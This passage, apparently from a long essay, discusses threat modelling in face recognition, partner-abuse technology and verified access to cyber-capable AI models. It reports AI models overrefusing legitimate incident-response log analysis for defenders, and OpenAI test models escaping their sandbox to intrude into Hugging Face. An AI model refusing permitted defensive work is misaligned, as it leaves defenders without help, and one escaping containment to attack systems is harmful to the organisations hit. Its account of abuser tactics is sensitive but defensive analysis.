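The app is also weak, but that has done little to restrain the agencies using it. Records obtained by WIRED, and quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, indicate that it was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. DHS has not published the app's error rate, but agents had used it more than 100,000 times by early 2026. ICE now plans to give a version to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to an internal document described in Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), a hostile commentary on reporting by the news site 404 Media.

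The app's failure to identify one man may have helped him. In January 2026 about a dozen agents surrounded the car of Abdikafi Abdullahi, a Somali American driver and US citizen, in Minneapolis. He says the app gave them the name of somebody called Ali. They scanned him again, could not identify him and left, though the small crowd filming them by then may also have influenced them. The app's errors did not help a woman whom agents had already detained in a raid. It returned two different names for her, both wrong, as 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports from an official's testimony. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. The senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee has warned that agents give them more weight than a birth certificate, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition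 Tech*.

In these cases, the software made mistakes without anyone trying to fool it. A system could be accurate on uncovered faces and still be easy to evade with a disguise. But the cases are evidence against the hope that a government will hold back because its tool is unreliable. If officials trust the output anyway, the errors fall on people who resemble someone else. Deliberate evasion helps people who know how to do it, but a man stopped by agents in a car park has no warning that he might need to.

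British police use of facial recognition is better evidence for the other side, because the cameras look for people on a watchlist. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras during a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, and that police made 173 arrests, roughly one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. A defence that let the cameras recognise such a suspect under a scarf would protect the suspect's possible victims, who are subjects of the system like everyone else in the street.

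The Home Office also says crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the trial, but it gives no comparison with similar places, so the cameras' contribution is unclear. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival the police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching conditions imposed on them. The other 79 had apparently done nothing that day to justify an arrest. Civil liberties groups want the police to stop using live face recognition until Parliament passes a law on it, and they point to a man wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match.

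Laws have restrained some police forces when the technology's weaknesses did not. More than 20 US jurisdictions have banned their local police from using face recognition, according to the ACLU of Maine. In November 2026 the British government promised a law that would let police use live face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. It also promised a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force breaking the rules. The rule as announced would still seem to permit cameras at a march if the police thought a wanted person might attend.

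Legal restraints can also disappear. ICE had previously confined face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. In 2023 a border official told the reporter who later wrote the Mother Jones article that the agency did not keep citizens' data for more than 12 hours. In October 2025 DHS removed from its website a policy setting out safeguards for the technology, and by March 2026 it had not published a replacement. A supporter of Albert and colleagues could fairly say that a ban is little comfort to people who fear an agency that can discard its own rules. But the most Albert and colleagues can then offer is a chance of evasion for some individuals, which may still matter a great deal to a particular organiser or photographer.

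### Remedies borrowed from the spyware debate

Albert and colleagues take their remedies from efforts to control commercial spyware, which governments have used against dissidents and human rights workers. They want vendors of machine-learning systems to adopt the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, investigate how customers will use their products, and refuse governments with poor records. They also want vendors to agree not to help a client harden a system where that would endanger civil liberties, such as when protesters are resisting an authoritarian government's face recognition. They think the people who secure these products should ask where the products will end up.

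The ban on hardening would have most effect where a client depends on a supplier. Mobile Fortify, for example, relies on technology from the Japanese company NEC, which could in principle decline to make it better at recognising disguised protesters. NEC did not respond to Mother Jones's request for comment. The ban would have much less effect on a state with its own engineers, who could use published robustness methods and toolkits released by companies such as Baidu. It would also leave the vendor to judge which protesters deserve protection, when its paying customer wants to identify them.

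Albert and colleagues also propose building restraints into the product, including compulsory logs of how clients use it and what attacks it faces, and an automatic shutdown if it detects misuse or an attempt to reconfigure it. The shutdown would itself be a defence, with the deployer as the attacker, and it would work only if the client's engineers could not switch it off. The logs could be dangerous in the wrong hands, because a record of attacks on a system that watches protests would show who tried to hide from it. Albert and colleagues do not specify who should receive the logs. They acknowledge that voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing abuses of spyware, and offer their own as a starting framework.

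## The case for starting from the people most at risk

Albert and colleagues wrote mainly about people with reason to fear a state. Many others have more reason to fear somebody they live with, but most threat models leave out attackers of this kind. Some researchers in security and human-computer interaction want designers to begin with at-risk people, meaning those whom attackers are more likely to target or who would suffer more from an attack. They argue that a defence designed to protect an average user from a distant stranger can fail the people with most to lose, and sometimes gives their attacker another way to harm them.

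### When the attacker knows the password

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) examines how abusive partners use technology. It draws on 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who help survivors, including case workers, lawyers and police officers. Participants described 27 types of attack, most of which needed little technical skill.

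Abusers often owned the victim's phone. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan whose bills listed the victim's calls. Victims had also shared passwords, either willingly when the relationship was good or later under threat. Abusers who didn't have the password could often answer the security questions because they had shared a life with the victim. Some gave a child a phone and used it to monitor the household after the couple separated, and the other parent may have no legal right to take that phone away.

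Freed and colleagues call this attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning one limited to the user interface. The abuser logs in as the victim, or makes the victim log in, and does only what the ordinary menus allow. No perturbation budget applies, because a phone-finding service is working as designed when it shows the phone's location to whoever has the password. Freed and colleagues recorded 47 accounts of abusers using location services, compared with three cases of confirmed spyware on a device.

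Ordinary security advice can backfire for victims of abuse. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. Some abusers took over a victim's account and turned on two-factor login with their own number, which locked the victim out. Removing spyware can also be dangerous, because an abuser who suddenly loses track of a victim may become more violent. One attorney described a client who put up with digital harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger.

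All the survivors were women, and nearly all had left the abuser. The counts also combine survivors with professionals who had seen many cases, so they don't show how common each attack is. But they undermine the idea that a white-box attacker is always the worst case, since a husband who knows the name of his wife's first school may be more dangerous than a stranger with a perfect copy of the model.

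Bellini (2024), writing about programmes that work with abusive partners, notes that most tools against fraud and phishing assume an attacker who wants money, whereas an abusive partner may want control. A victim's needs also change over time. Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues (2017), in *Stories from survivors*, divide survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. Changing a password may be urgent after an escape, but it may start a fight while the abuser is still in the house.

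### Ten things that put people at risk

Few designers could study every at-risk group separately. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: A Framework for Unifying At-Risk User Research*, looked for what the groups have in common. They screened 6,428 papers from eight conferences held between 2016 and 2020, added a few that they already knew, and kept 85. These covered 31 kinds of population, from foster teenagers to people caught up in armed conflict. The team drew up its categories from 27 of the papers. Pairs of researchers then coded samples of the rest independently, and the team divided up the remainder only once the pairs agreed closely. They arrived at ten risk factors:

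| Source of risk | Factors | An example from the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Law or politics; oppression or stigma; social expectations | Sudan's government shut off mobile data in 2019 to hinder activists |
| Relationships | Knowing the attacker; relying on a third party; access to other at-risk people | Refugees give caseworkers their passwords to get help with job applications |
| Personal circumstances | Prominence; lack of money or time; unmet accessibility needs; access to something sensitive | Hospital emergency staff reuse passwords because they have to work fast |

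Risk factors can make one another worse. Many transgender people face hostility from strangers, but a well-known transgender activist is more likely to be targeted by a sustained harassment campaign. A survivor of partner abuse who has little money may be unable to replace a phone that the abuser controls.

A designer could use the list to test an identity check like those benefits agencies use. If the check sends a code to a phone, it will shut out some homeless people who can't keep up with their phone bills. If it asks for a date of birth, it will give weak protection to some refugees from places that don't record birthdays, because American officials assigned them all 1 January. Warford and colleagues call these "broken technology assumptions". They found others in products designed on the assumption that each account has one user, or that each user will remember a different strong password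 for every account.

The framework depends on what researchers had chosen to study, mostly people in Western countries and especially the United States. A missing link between a factor and a group means only that none of the papers reported one.

### Asking people what threatens them

Experts still write this kind of checklist. The Oxford Internet Institute, describing a project on feminist approaches to cybersecurity, complains that experts decide what counts as a threat, "positioning their worldview as an objective 'threat model'". The project instead used participatory threat modelling, in which people outside the profession say what they need protection from.

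For *Participatory Threat Modelling*, Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues (2021) ran eight workshops with about 90 people, half of them in person in Britain and half online. They required no expertise from participants, advertised on noticeboards, on social media and in newsletters, and worked with groups such as Victims of Image Crime.

The organisers began each workshop by explaining who they were and why they were there. Participants discussed what they wanted to protect in their online lives, what made them feel threatened and what they wanted to improve. Those who agreed to take part in the research could type anonymous answers, which appeared on a shared screen for others to respond to. The organisers then helped people make practical changes to their own security. Each workshop ended with a discussion of what cybersecurity is and how it should develop. Slupska and colleagues later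 coded 419 typed answers, along with focus groups and interviews.

Participants mentioned stolen passwords and online banking, but often worried more about their reputations and about people they knew. One trans participant lived in a country that would not let them change their legal name, so every bank transaction risked outing them. A woman worried about what a male technician might see on her device. People whose former partners had posted intimate images of them described strangers who kept sharing the links. None of these harms requires anyone to break into a system, and in the banking example the harm came from an accurate record of the participant's legal name.

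In *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the method with 33 women in China, aged 18 to 35, who lived alone or had done so. Before mentioning any technology, the moderator asked what made them feel safe at home. The women talked about couriers who knew their address, and one recalled a drunken male flatmate on the other side of a flimsy door. When the moderator raised deepfakes, they worried less about fake pornography than about fraudsters copying their faces or voices to trick their parents out of money. One woman had told her parents to test any caller who asked for money in her name, for example by asking how old she was when she fell off a wall and ended up in hospital.

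The workshops are better at finding threats than at measuring them. In one study, the prompts may have steered the discussion, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they kept the threats women raised unprompted separate from the rest. Participants in Slupska and colleagues' workshops tended to be well educated and fairly comfortable with technology, and they did not help design the method. Many ran out of time to deal with the threats they had named.

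### Who might attack a voice assistant?

*The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants* (Lei, Tu and colleagues, 2017) applied a conventional threat model to Amazon's Alexa, a voice assistant that uses a learned model to recognise speech. The victim owned the device, and the attacker was elsewhere but could play commands through another device in the home, such as a hacked Bluetooth speaker. The paper showed that this attacker could open a door or place an order. It did not consider an attacker who enters the room.

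Lei and colleagues proposed a defence that used the home's Wi-Fi signal to detect movement, so that Alexa would take commands only when somebody was indoors. In 100 minutes of tests with six people, movement outdoors never switched Alexa on. They reasoned that attackers would mostly strike while the owner was out to avoid being heard, but a partner who wants to frighten someone may want to be heard.

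*Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020), a review of smart homes and intimate-partner violence, observes that designers normally assume the people in a home trust one another. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, adapts four standard questions to drop that assumption. Designers ask which features an abuser could use, how the abuse might happen and what changes would limit it, and after release they monitor the product to check whether they were right. For the question of what can go wrong, *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025), which uses smart speakers as its case study, offers a list called HARMS: harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance.

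Applying these questions to Alexa, and adding the people whom He and colleagues' participants feared, might give a list like this:

| Possible attacker | What they have | What they might do | Would the movement check stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote burglar | A hacked speaker in the home | Open a door | Yes, if nobody is in |
| A partner living there | The run of the house, and perhaps the account | Blast music at night, or order goods in the victim's name | No |
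| A former partner who set it up | The password | Read past commands or change settings | No, since they need not speak |
| A flatmate or repair worker | Time in the room | Give commands, or find out who lives there | No |
| The company, or a state that demands its records | Stored recordings | Learn about the household | No |

Only the first attacker was in the original threat model. The fixes for the others are mostly changes to accounts and settings, such as making it easy to remove a former partner's access. Even these changes need care, because an abuser who is notified of one could realize that the victim is preparing to leave.

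### Safety as a property of the whole arrangement

Making Alexa's speech model more robust, for instance against commands hidden in music, would help mainly against the burglar. Researchers in system safety would expect this. Their discipline grew out of studying accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and power stations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety emerges from people, organisations and machines working together, whereas robustness is a property of one component. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

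One example is an American healthcare model that helped decide which patients received extra care. Its developers used past spending as a stand-in for how ill people were. Because Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Nobody attacked the model, and a more robust version would have made the same mistake.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate face recognition can help a malicious government persecute a minority, and airlines can fly safely with imperfect weather predictions because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Kroll and colleagues don't go as far, and treat robustness as necessary for responsible design. Which view fits better probably depends on whether anyone can catch the error. A pilot can check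 a forecast against the sky, but a benefits claimant rejected by software may have nobody to appeal to.

Chatbot advice raises a similar problem. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) includes a real question from someone who wanted to completely remove the tracking software their ex-husband had put on all their devices. Technically correct instructions for removing it may still put that person in danger if the ex-husband notices. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites an expert review of four models, two of them built to address partner violence, in which 60% of responses lacked critical safety warnings.

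Thinking about the whole system doesn't guarantee that at-risk people come first. Safety engineers start by defining the losses they want to prevent, and a company could list only its own. Workshops with at-risk people are one way to add theirs. Considering the whole system also makes testing harder, since researchers can compare two models' robustness in a laboratory, even group by group, but can't easily test what happens within a marriage. It does help assign responsibility, because Dobbe holds that developers and deployers should prevent failures they can foresee instead of expecting users to spot them. Slupska similarly warns that guides to digital self-defence, though important, can create extra work for survivors who already have too much to deal with.

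### Conflicting needs, costs and rare cases

Warford and colleagues acknowledge that at-risk groups' needs are "sometimes contradictory". Participants in the study by He and colleagues used cameras and smart locks for protection, but in a shared home the same camera can let one partner watch the other. Location tracking helps some parents and carers look after people, but it also helps abusers find their victims. Warford and colleagues recommend working from shared risk factors and giving people more choices and controls. That is sensible where each person has their own device, but in a shared home whoever controls the account can undo the other person's choice.

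At-risk people may also disagree about whom to fear. Women living alone in a study by He and colleagues tolerated state surveillance as a substitute for having someone at home to protect them, while Albert and colleagues' protesters wanted to escape it. Many of the women also rejected the label "vulnerable", and the researchers did not class them as at-risk. Somebody still has to decide whose risk comes first, and that choice can be as political as defending a police camera. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who do this kind of work. One had met scepticism when studying groups the law often treats as criminal, as if recording the threats to them meant endorsing what they did.

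The work is slow. Usman and colleagues' interviewees described attending community events for no academic reward, fending off scammers and bots that signed up as participants, and feeling depressed when they had no useful advice for someone in danger. Findings from one organisation often didn't apply to another.

Taking part in research can also put people at risk. Freed and colleagues collected no signatures, and warned survivors that taking the information sheet home might reveal where they had been. In another study, He and colleagues let women join without video and stored the recordings on encrypted servers in Britain, to reduce the risk from state surveillance. Publishing a list of attacks may teach abusers new ones, but Freed and colleagues judged that the abuse was already so widespread that security researchers needed the details.

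They also suggest a cheaper and safer method, in which an engineer uses what survivors have already reported to examine each new feature from an abuser's point of view. This spares survivors from explaining themselves to every company. But it still relies on the engineer's imagination, which was the complaint about ordinary threat modelling.

Partner violence is not rare, which weakens another objection, that designing for rare cases burdens everyone else. Freed and colleagues cite reports that one in three women and one in six men experience partner violence at some point in their lives. Those figures include violence that doesn't involve technology, and the share of people at risk at any one time is smaller. A company using Raff and colleagues' formula could still easily miss the problem, because p counts attacked inputs, not harmed people. An abuser who checks a victim's location once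 a day would barely change p.

How much other users lose depends on the change. Freed and colleagues imagine a site that displays a user's recent locations on its welcome page, and removing them would inconvenience few people. They also suggest software that looks for signs that the person logged in is an abuser, but this could cause many false alarms because plenty of couples share accounts willingly. They did not test the idea, but they propose that professionals could switch the monitoring on for a particular victim, so most other couples would not be monitored.

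## The case for giving the strongest models to verified defenders, and whom it leaves out

Freed and colleagues proposed letting professionals switch on extra monitoring for one victim, which works only if somebody can tell a professional from an abuser. Companies that sell language models have a similar problem with computer security. Their strongest models can find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limit public access to these abilities, but Anthropic and OpenAI offer them to people and organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked. This arrangement is called verified access.

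### Why providers check the person as well as the request

A hospital's security team might ask a model to find a weakness in the hospital's patient database and prove that the weakness is real. A criminal who wanted to steal the records could make exactly the same request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) uses this argument to justify the safeguards on the company's public models, which "block most cyber work". These safeguards include filters that screen users' requests and refusals the model learned in training.

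Suppose a thousand people ask for the same exploit in the same words, and one of them is a criminal. A filter that reads only the request has to help all of them or none. If the provider also checks who is asking, it can help most of the other 999 and has some chance of stopping or tracing the criminal. The check can do better than the filter even if it makes mistakes. But if the exploit is dangerous enough, the check has to catch nearly all criminals, because one person can use the exploit against many victims.

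The companies also want to give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as its best within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Defenders who get such a model first can fix flaws before attackers find them.

Giving the strongest models to verified defenders could help people who never use them. If Microsoft uses one to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a village clinic gets the fix in its next update. The clinic doesn't need access to the model, but this only works if the organisations with access fix what they find and the clinic installs the update.

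### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. By the time the project began, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

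Much of the world's software depends on open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model across Project Glasswing, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Zemlin (2026) wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the best security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and argued that maintainers needed them free. Zemlin had an interest in the project he was endorsing, because he runs the Linux Foundation, which was a launch partner and channelled $2.5 million of the donations.

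In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Giving such organisations priority is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. But it would put a small charity for survivors of abuse near the bottom of the list, however badly an attack might hurt the people it helps.

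Partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found another 5,500 flaws by October.

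By 2 November, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company's public dashboard showed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects and known patches for 629, or about 12%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public register. Garrity and Anthropic roughly agree on how many flaws the company had reported, so they probably differ over what counts as fixed.

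Neither count covers the partners' own products. Apple can assign paid engineers to a flaw in its own code, while Anthropic has to wait for a volunteer to deal with a flaw in somebody else's. The open-source figures therefore can't show that Glasswing failed inside the large companies, though outsiders have little evidence that it succeeded there. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details.

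Some of the burden has fallen on the maintainers the project was meant to help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity ones. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had found, and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Those maintainers had agreed to the extra work, but each false report still took time they could have spent fixing a real flaw.

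When Anthropic announced a new security programme in October 2026, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). It offered open-source projects free, regular scans from its strongest models through a service, OSS Scanner. Maintainers who sign up sort the findings themselves, which gives them more control but leaves them with the same work. If they can't keep up, many flaws will still be unfixed when attackers get comparable models.

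### OpenAI's two tiers and Google's limited release

In June, OpenAI described the aim of its Daybreak programme as helping to "democratize" the patching of software (*Daybreak*, 2026). In August, it divided access into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen security requests. It is meant for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people who need to write exploits or test systems by attacking them with permission. Both individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires legal assurances about what they will do.

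OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login:

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because it removes only the outer filters. The underlying model is still trained to refuse the most sensitive requests, and OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. The choice of tier therefore matters a great deal to someone whose job is to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

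The test behind the 2.0% figure concentrated on requests close to an attack, so the figure doesn't mean that Blue is useless for defence. OpenAI did not give a comparable figure for everyday defensive work, such as analysing a suspicious file, although it acknowledged that its general safeguards can block legitimate defenders. The test also measured willingness to help, not skill. On another OpenAI test, in which models had to find flaws and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

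Google similarly released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a limited group in September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

These decisions give a few companies influence over the whole security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release to everyone. This doesn't make the danger less real, but when Anthropic or OpenAI decides who counts as a defender, it is also choosing its customers.

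### The attack logs that commercial models refused

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its responders wanted a language model to help them examine more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had done and which passwords and other credentials it had touched.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its responders first sent the incident logs to leading models run by commercial providers. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. With GLM 5.2,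 the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

The disclosure did not name the commercial models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had reduced some of their usual refusals to test their hacking ability, and they had escaped from the test environment. So the safeguards hindered the people investigating an attack by models whose developer had relaxed their safeguards. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defence.

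The Hugging Face incident is a strong case against relying on filters that read only the request. It is less clear what it implies for verified access, because OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own verified-access programme only afterwards. Supporters of verified access could reasonably say that the responders should have had it already. But many organisations won't think to apply until they are under attack, and this intrusion unfolded over a weekend. Even under its current rules, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* aims to decide applications for the lowest tier in two days.

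One incident can't show how often models refuse defenders' requests or how much harm those refusals do. Hugging Face did not report that the refusals made the damage worse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models, which suggests the problem was not confined to one company.

Hugging Face called the experience "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. That is easier for an AI company than for most of its readers. GLM 5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Storing them at one byte each would take about 753 gigabytes of memory, and processing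 logs would take more. A small firm could compress the model or rent machines in the cloud, but somebody there would need to know how, and to have tried it before an attack.

### Which countries get access

Glasswing's June expansion went beyond the United States, but apparently not to many poorer countries. IDM, an Australian trade publication, repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and eight in Europe. India is the only one that is not rich. Anthropic declined to confirm the list, which may be incomplete because the company said there were more than 15 countries. Anthropic also said it intended to extend the programme much further.

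People in other countries may still benefit from fixes to software used everywhere, but they will benefit less if their banks or ministries run locally written systems that no partner has reason to scan. An organisation in Nairobi or Dhaka could well have more trouble hiring staff to fix a flaw, but any organisation, however well staffed, has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

India had sought access to Mythos before the expansion. Pranesh Prakash, an Indian technology-policy analyst, thought this was a mistake. In April, he warned in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (Prakash, 2026) that if India's critical infrastructure depended on American models, a change in US foreign policy could take its defences away.

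Something close to this happened about six weeks later. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model for approved users. On 12 June it announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended them for every customer, including Americans (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). Access returned on 1 July.

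The government cited national security. Anthropic believed the order was a response to research showing a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a workaround. In an open letter, 54 security professionals and vendors asked the government to lift the order, arguing that models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi had equivalent abilities. Some signatories had a commercial interest in keeping access, but those rival models weaken the argument that withdrawing Anthropic's would keep such abilities from foreign attackers.

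In threat-model terms, the order treated everyone without US citizenship as a possible attacker. It put a German hospital's security team, or a foreign engineer at an American bank, in the same category as a foreign criminal. Verified access is supposed to avoid this by basing access on what each person does. The episode showed that a government can, overnight, override a company's judgement about who is a defender.

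### Would open models protect more people?

An organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides. Prakash therefore wanted India to rely on open models, and thought they were already good enough. Aisle, a security firm, had used smaller, cheaper open models to reproduce many of the discoveries Anthropic had publicised. In another study Prakash cited, a group of open models working together found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. Prakash added that most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has patched, so a country may gain more from a cheap model it can run all the time than from occasional use of the best one.

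Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a similar argument after the July intrusion. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Fortune (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue argued that defenders need AI agents because attackers already use them and ignore any rules. In Delangue's view, open release is the fastest way to give everyone these abilities, not only the biggest companies. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its responders had also just needed one to deal with the intrusion.

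David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew a different lesson from the same incident, arguing that American companies should stop restricting their models on tasks that Chinese models will perform. Lifting those restrictions would have helped Hugging Face's responders, but it would leave defenders just as dependent on the companies.

But open models also let attackers work without anyone's permission. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot see who is using them, cut off a criminal, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anthropic warned in its June announcement that attacks could become much more frequent once models as strong as Mythos were available without safeguards.

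Keeping models closed does not guarantee protection against this. Prakash noted that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the companies that restrict access most carefully, so the incident is poor evidence that the danger comes mainly from open models.

How much an open release would help attackers depends partly on the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Aisle's result concerns finding flaws, while ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests based on real flaws, measures whether a model can turn a flaw it has been told about into a working attack. In results from May 2026 that Willison quotes, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Every other combination of model and software tested succeeded on fewer than 15. At that point, restricting the best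 models kept a rare ability from people who might misuse it, even if cheaper models could find many of the same flaws.

Such a lead may not last long. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in mid-June, about ten weeks after Glasswing began. SiliconANGLE considered it as capable as Fable 5, while Forlini cites a report that put it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Neither comparison measures hacking ability. But once anyone can download a model that does a given task well, refusing that task on a commercial model mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. The refusal might still stop an attacker who lacks the skill or money to run a large model.

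The argument for restriction is therefore strongest for the newest abilities and weakest for tasks that a free model could already do, like Hugging Face's log analysis. A provider could reserve exploit-writing for verified users and let anyone investigate an attack on their own systems. But the logs they would submit contain the attack itself, so a filter strict enough to stop people developing exploits may still block the investigator.

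### Wider access since the summer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made access easier since the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who thought Daybreak Blue fixed the problem Hugging Face's responders had met. That is plausible, since Blue covers incident response and removes the outer filters. It would be easier to judge if OpenAI published how often Blue users are still refused when they submit logs.

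Anthropic tried sharing the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving more people direct use of it. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that some business customers could have the model scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also planned to let security companies build the model into their products on similar terms, and offered $35 million in credits to groups helping to secure open-source software. A small firm that already buys one of these security products could benefit without proving that it is a defender. Hugging Face's responders needed to put their own questions to a model, so the arrangement would have helped them only if a product had been built for their kind of investigation.

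In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its existing programme for vetted security teams. Applicants now choose among three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Writing exploits, attacking systems with the owner's permission | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
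| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now use a kind of model that Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organisations in April. The researcher has to pay for an account, show government photo identification and perhaps take a live selfie. Selfie checks can make more mistakes with some people than with others. Even a highly skilled individual still can't apply for the Red Team tier, whereas OpenAI accepts individuals in both of its tiers.

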